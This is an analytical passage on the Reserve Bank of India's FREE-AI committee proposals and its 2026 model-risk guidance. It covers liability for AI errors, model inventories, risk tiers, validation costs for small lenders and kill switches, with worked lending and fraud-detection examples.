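The committee's most debatable proposal is graded liability. The committee observed that legal liability is usually all or nothing, so whoever causes harm is liable for it. It thought this a poor fit for AI because AI output is probabilistic. Even a well-built model will sometimes be wrong, and some models give different answers to the same question. The committee argued that if supervisors punished every mistake, developers would restrict AI systems so heavily that useful ones might never appear.

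Under the FREE-AI report's proposals, a bank would remain fully liable for a customer's loss, but the supervisor would take a "tolerant supervisory stance" towards a first or one-off failure if the bank had proper safeguards, such as incident reporting, root-cause investigations, red teaming and independent audits. This tolerance would end if the bank committed repeated breaches, was grossly negligent or failed to fix known problems.

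The argument from probability is weaker than it looks. Loan officers make mistakes too, and a supervisor doesn't need a special rule to judge whether a bank took reasonable care. Also, many of the models in the RBI's surveys followed fixed rules, so they would normally give the same answer to the same input.

The committee proposed that an incident report should not by itself lead to a penalty if the bank disclosed everything and corrected the problem in time. It argued that a bank that expects a fine for admitting an error has a reason to keep quiet, and other banks with similar models may then make the same error. The committee wanted banks to report incidents promptly, as is done in aviation.

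The conditions for tolerance are demanding. With only 14 percent of AI users running regular audits in early 2025, most would not have qualified.

### A lending model that errs twice

Suppose a market trader asks a bank for a ₹50,000 loan. She has repaid her earlier loans on time, but the bank's model treats a lack of tax filings as a sign that she will default, and the bank refuses her. She borrows the money from a moneylender for a year at 36 percent interest instead of the bank's 14 percent, so the mistake costs her an extra ₹11,000.

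Under the committee's proposal, the bank would owe her compensation for that loss however good its safeguards were. The committee didn't give a formula, but the extra interest is an obvious starting point. She would find it harder to discover that a model had caused the refusal and to show that a sound decision would have been in her favour. The RBI's digital lending rules would help her because they already require lenders to assess borrowers in an auditable way. The committee also wanted customers to be able to challenge AI decisions.

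If the bank had audited and red-teamed the model, reported the error and traced its cause, the supervisor would give it a reasonable chance to correct the model before considering a penalty. A bank that had skipped these steps would not be entitled to leniency, even for a first error.

Six months later, the bank still hasn't corrected the model, which refuses a second trader for the same reason. The bank would owe him compensation on the same terms. This time the supervisor could take full action, including a fine based on how serious the case is, because the bank knew about the fault and didn't fix it.

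The outcome is less clear if the bank corrected the first fault and the second trader is harmed by a different one, such as a mix-up with another man's credit record. The committee did not say whether two unrelated errors count as a repeat. It also did not define a "first" failure, which could mean the first at the bank, the first in that model or the first of its kind. A model could refuse ten thousand traders before anyone noticed, and the bank might still count that as one error.

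A separate recommendation, for lighter compliance on small loans, could also cover both traders. The committee gave loans under ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees) as an example. It wanted to bring first-time borrowers into formal finance and thought the burden of validating models might deter lenders. Basic fairness and accountability would still apply. But reducing model validation is a poor way to save money, because applicants for the smallest loans are often the least able to cope with or contest a wrong refusal.

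### Doubts about tolerance, cost and outsourcing

The tolerant stance worried Srijan Nagar, although his industry might gain from it. Nagar, a co-founder of FinBox, which supplies technology to lenders, wrote in *Can RBI really afford to go all-in on AI in finance?* (2025) that the stance sounded like something a tech company would ask for. He asked what the true cost of such "unprecedented tolerance" could be. He attributed the stance to the RBI, although it was only the committee's proposal. His concern is still reasonable, because a customer who never learns of an error will not claim compensation, and the threat of a fine gives the bank another reason to look for errors.

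Lawyers raised practical problems. Chambers' *A framework for using AI in the Indian financial sector* cited preliminary reports that firms might need significant investment and operational changes, including new governance structures and training. These costs would be hardest on small lenders, since the cost of a policy or an audit doesn't fall in proportion to a bank's size. The committee suggested that industry bodies write a template policy and develop a voluntary toolkit for testing models, which would help more with the paperwork than with the shortage of skilled staff.

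Lawyers writing in Legal 500 considered enforceability the main issue because the framework is only advisory. They expected large banks to move quickly and smaller lenders and fintechs to delay or dilute the changes. They also found it unclear how liability would be allocated.

Liability is especially hard to allocate when outside suppliers are involved, and the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan highlighted the committee's treatment of outsourcing. In the committee's view, a bank that uses another company's model in its own operations is not outsourcing, and its ordinary internal controls apply. Hiring a company that uses AI to deliver a service is outsourcing, but the existing rules for such contracts don't explicitly cover AI. The committee suggested contract clauses that would require suppliers to disclose when they or their subcontractors use AI.

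A lender might send applications to a software company's server and receive a score a second later. The lender could call this using a model, while a supervisor could call it buying a service, so the distinction may be hard to make in practice. The committee would hold the lender responsible to the borrower in either case.

The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, also said in August 2026 that final responsibility for a bank's decision must stay with the bank, not with a vendor or an algorithm. He referred to the committee's recommendations, according to Retail Banker International, which reported the remarks. That December the RBI issued guidance on model risk that covers AI and third-party systems, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*.

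### The sutras become national principles

The IT ministry adopted all seven of the committee's principles, or sutras, in its November 2025 guidelines, so the principles spread faster than the recommendations. Singh worked at the ministry while he sat on the RBI's committee. Matthan, another committee member, helped draft the guidelines and defended them as an aid to innovation, the priority in the third sutra.

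The sutras were easy to adopt because they contain little specific to finance. They may be harder to enforce outside finance, where a recruitment website that uses AI to reject job applicants, for example, may have no regulator with the powers the RBI has over banks.

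## The RBI's 2026 guidance on model risk

The FREE-AI committee could only advise the RBI. On 3 December 2026, the RBI issued its own guidance on model risk, which applies to AI and to much simpler tools. The guidance is almost entirely about controlling models and omits most of the committee's proposals for promoting AI.

### From credit models to all models

The RBI's work on model risk began before the committee was formed, with an August 2024 draft circular titled *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*. The draft covered only lending, including how firms choose borrowers, price loans and provide for losses.

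On 24 June 2026 the RBI released a wider draft. It explained on its consultation page that the use of models had expanded significantly and that firms were relying on them, including AI, for many kinds of decisions (RBI, 2026). The RBI took comments until 24 July and issued the final text a little over four months later. SEBI had opened its consultation a year before the RBI did, but was still preparing its guidelines in late November.

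In a press release, RBI (2026) listed eleven kinds of firm that the draft covered, including commercial banks, rural co-operatives, non-bank lenders and credit information companies (which keep borrowers' records). According to EconoTimes, the final guidance covers the same firms. Neither list includes non-bank payment companies, although they also have to detect fraud.

The final guidance also matches the draft on the main duties that EconoTimes reported, including those on vendors' models, risk tiers and human oversight. The EconoTimes report was brief, so some of the draft's more detailed provisions may have changed.

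### How far the guidance binds a bank

Some of the coverage made the draft sound stricter than it was. Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) described "rules" and things banks "must" do, but the RBI's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) expresses every duty with "should". The draft cites no statutory power and describes its purpose as assisting firms. If it conflicts with the RBI's binding directions, the directions prevail.

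If the final text keeps that wording, a bank would not normally face a fine just for departing from the guidance. The 2024 draft was a circular. The RBI has since widened the subject and chosen a less binding form.

The June draft had no start date or transition period, and EconoTimes reported neither for the final guidance. A bank that lacks a model inventory or a validator can't tell from the draft or the EconoTimes report how long it has to get one.

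### Models, inventory and risk tiers

The draft defines a model as a system that takes in data and assumptions, processes them, and produces results that a firm uses in its operations or decisions. A tool that materially affects decisions counts even if the firm has never thought of it as a model. The RBI gives the example of a spreadsheet for pricing loans, which counts as a model if staff use it to set the rate a borrower pays.

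*RBI’s Draft Model Risk Management Guidelines, 2026*, by the advisory firm Vinod Kothari, highlighted this wide scope for non-bank lenders. The scope also matters for small banks because, although few urban co-operative banks were using AI in early 2025, many of the others probably price loans on a spreadsheet.

Each firm should keep an inventory of its models, including those under development and those it has retired. Staff should not use a model that isn't listed. Each entry lists the people responsible, the model's purpose and risk tier, the other models it depends on, and the main findings of past checks. Retired models stay in the inventory for at least ten years, which would help if a borrower challenged an old decision.

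The firm also sorts its models into risk tiers and reviews the tiers at least once a year. The tier depends mainly on how much the model matters to the business and its customers and how hard it is to understand. For AI, the firm also considers how much it relies on the output and how much the model decides by itself. A low score on one factor should not cancel out a high score on another, so a simple model that decides every loan would still rank as risky. The RBI left the number of tiers and the cut-offs to each firm, so two banks could put the same product in different tiers.

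### Who is responsible for a model

The draft divides work on a model among four roles. The table's right-hand column shows who might fill them at a small bank that buys a fraud-detection model.

| Role | Task | At a small bank |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Keeps the model in line with its purpose and the rules | Head of payments |
| Developer | Designs, trains, tests and documents it | The vendor |
| Validator | Checks independently that it is fit for use | Someone outside the payments team and the vendor |
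| Approver | Decides whether it can go live | The board's risk committee, if the model is high-risk |

The board approves the overall framework and decides how much model risk the firm will accept. Its risk management committee reads the validation reports on high-risk models and approves their use. The committee also oversees AI models and models from outside vendors, whatever their tier. At a small bank that buys all its software, nearly every model would come before the committee, leaving it less time for the riskiest ones.

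Under the "three lines of defence", the model's owner is the first line, an independent risk and validation team is the second, and internal audit is the third, so that people with different interests check the model for mistakes. This works less well in a bank where the same few people fill all three roles.

A firm is as accountable for a vendor's model as for its own. It should validate the model itself even if the vendor supplies a certificate. The contract should give the firm enough technical documentation to do so, a right of audit for itself and its supervisor, and a way to end the contract. The audit right would give the RBI some access to technology companies it doesn't regulate, but only if the vendor agrees to it. DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that if the vendor won't disclose enough about an AI model,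 the firm has to identify the risks of what it can't see and might have to restrict its use of the model.

Firms should also consider how much they depend on a small number of AI providers. Business Standard's *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks* (2026) reports that RBI deputy governor Rohit Jain returned to this issue in September, warning that reliance on a small group of cloud and AI companies could spread disruption from one institution to another. A single bank can do little about that risk except keep a fallback.

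### The extra duties for AI

Under the RBI's guidance, a firm should set how explainable each AI model must be, with a higher standard for models that make important decisions or strongly affect customers. A firm can still use a model that nobody can fully explain if it compensates, for example by checking outputs before acting on them, validating the model more often or limiting what it does. This is more workable than the standard SEBI proposed, though it leaves the firm to judge how much explanation is enough.

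Firms should also test models for bias, test how they handle unusual or hostile inputs, and watch for drift. Chatbots and other customer-facing models need further safeguards. Customers should know that they are dealing with AI and be able to ask for a person.

In the section on consumers, the RBI says a firm should not use any model that harms a consumer. This is much too broad, because every lending model sometimes harms a good borrower by refusing them a loan. The RBI presumably meant serious or avoidable harm.

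The news coverage concentrated on the "kill switch". ThePrint reported it along with the board's responsibility for AI-driven decisions, and Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) described it as the ability to immediately shut down a model that produces harmful or wrong outputs. In the draft, the kill switch is one of several ways to override, suspend or deactivate a model, and there are no details on how fast it should work, who may use it or what should trigger it.

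The draft also covers fallbacks, such as manual work or a substitute system, because a kill switch is useful only if the bank can manage without the model. Under the draft, people who oversee AI should know enough to challenge it, and the firm should guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting an answer because a machine gave it.

### A small bank buys a fraud model

Suppose a co-operative bank handles 100,000 payments a month, of which 50 are fraudulent. A vendor offers a model that it says catches 90 percent of frauds and wrongly stops only 1 percent of genuine payments. At those rates, the bank would catch 45 frauds a month and hold up about 1,000 genuine payments.

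Before buying the model, the bank writes down why it wants it and what could go wrong. It checks the vendor's record and the data behind the model, and negotiates the contract. The bank then adds the model to its inventory and puts it in the high-risk tier because it can block customers' money without human approval.

The validator tests the model on the bank's own past payments. Many customers are farmers whose accounts are quiet for months and then receive a large sum at harvest. A model trained on city accounts flags this pattern as suspicious. The model stops 3 percent of genuine payments, or about 3,000 a month. An employee checking 100 of these a day would soon start releasing them without looking. The vendor's certificate could be accurate for city banks without revealing this problem.

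The bank asks the vendor to make the model less sensitive. The model now catches 40 frauds a month and wrongly stops 800 payments. The board's risk committee reads the validation report, decides the trade-off is worthwhile and approves the model. The payments team keeps its old fixed limits as a fallback.

Five months later the vendor updates the model overnight, and by morning it is blocking nearly every payment. The head of payments switches it off and goes back to the fixed limits. Under the draft, the bank should already have decided which changes the vendor could make automatically and which were large enough to need new validation and approval. The draft's list of contract terms doesn't require the vendor to give notice of updates, so the bank would have to think of adding that itself.

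At the annual review, the bank reassesses the model's tier, and the committee sees the results. The bank also examines the shutdown, the payments its staff released by hand and any complaints. A farmer whose payment the model held could use the bank's grievance process. But she might never learn that a fraud model was involved, because the bank has to tell people about AI only when a model deals with customers directly, and a fraud model works in the background.

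### The cost for small lenders

Independent validation is the most expensive requirement for a small bank. The newsletter All About Fintech called the independent validator a structural cost for small lenders. Testing a fraud model takes about as much work for 20,000 customers as for 20 million. In *Model built or bought, the risk is still yours*, the consultancy Uniqus expected the change to be steepest for non-bank lenders, small finance banks and digital lenders.

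*The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles*, by the risk research firm Chartis, was more enthusiastic, calling the draft one of the most significant developments in model risk management anywhere. Research firms and consultancies sell advice on such work, so they have some reason to find it important.

In the draft, the RBI told firms to apply the principles in proportion to their scale and the risk of their models, but it did not identify any duty that a small lender could drop. EconoTimes reported no exemption in the final guidance either, and vendors' models still need independent validation, so the complaint about cost still seems valid.

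Sharing validation work would help. If thirty co-operative banks buy the same fraud model, one outside team could test the common parts, and each bank could then check the results on its own payments. The draft bars banks from relying on the vendor's word but doesn't mention shared validation, so it would be useful for the RBI to clarify that this is allowed.

In July 2026 the RBI published separate draft guidance on data governance, which would add to firms' obligations. It covers the quality, origin and sharing of data. Firms would set up a data governance committee of the board and keep a single authoritative version of each piece of data, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). They would also appoint data owners, stewards and custodians, as Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026) reported.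 The model draft refers firms to their own data governance for the data they build models with. For a small bank, the two drafts together would mean seven named roles and another board committee.

### AI agents

The draft fits single models better than AI agents. Suppose a bank's agent reads a complaint, looks up the account, decides on a refund and sends the money. Each part might pass its own validation, yet the agent as a whole could pay the wrong person. The draft's definition of a model is wide enough to cover the whole agent, and its inventory records links between models. But validating an agent means testing long chains of actions, and stopping the agent halfway could leave a refund approved but unpaid. The draft has no specific provisions for either problem.

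EconoTimes also reported nothing about agents in the final guidance, only that further AI requirements may follow, with no timetable. Four days after the guidance came out, the RBI published a speech by another deputy governor, Swaminathan J. According to IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), he asked how a bank could tell a payment its customer had authorised from one that an AI agent made with her credentials but against her intentions. The guidance on model risk can't settle this, because it covers models that banks use and this agent belongs to the customer. The co-operative bank would have to use its fraud model to tell the two payments apart.

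### What became of the committee's recommendations

The RBI's June 2026 draft includes much of what the committee proposed for firms' internal controls, and usually extends it from AI to all models. The table compares the draft with the main FREE-AI recommendations.

| FREE-AI recommendation | In the June 2026 draft? |
|---|---|
| AI policy approved by the board | Yes, as a framework for all models |
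| Inventory of AI systems | Yes, for all models |
| Red teaming | Yes, especially for generative and customer-facing models |
| Telling customers about AI and offering a person | Yes, for models that deal with customers |
| Audits of AI | Partly: internal audit, but no certificate that data is unbiased |
| Incident reports | Partly: reports inside the firm, but none to the RBI |
| Public disclosure of AI use and safeguards | No |
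| Anonymised register for the whole sector | No |
| Lighter compliance for small loans | No |
| Tolerant supervisory stance | No |
| Sandbox, shared data, Indian models and a fund | No |

The lack of promised leniency matters most to banks. The RBI has asked for many of the safeguards that the committee set as conditions for leniency, but has not promised leniency in return. A bank that finds a fault in its lending model still does not know how its supervisor will react if it reports the fault. Customers are less affected, since the bank would have owed them compensation in either case.

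The absence of the sandbox and the fund is less surprising, because guidance on model risk would be an unusual place to announce them. The governor, Sanjay Malhotra, evidently shares the committee's wish for more AI. In a speech to bankers on 11 August, reported by IANS (2026), he compared AI's importance to Indian banking this decade with that of liberalisation in the 1990s. TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reports that he also said AI could approve loans people would have turned down, and that banks should treat it "not merely as a risk to be contained". Under the guidance, a small lender that wants to try using AI to assess borrowers with no credit history would have to arrange the validation itself.
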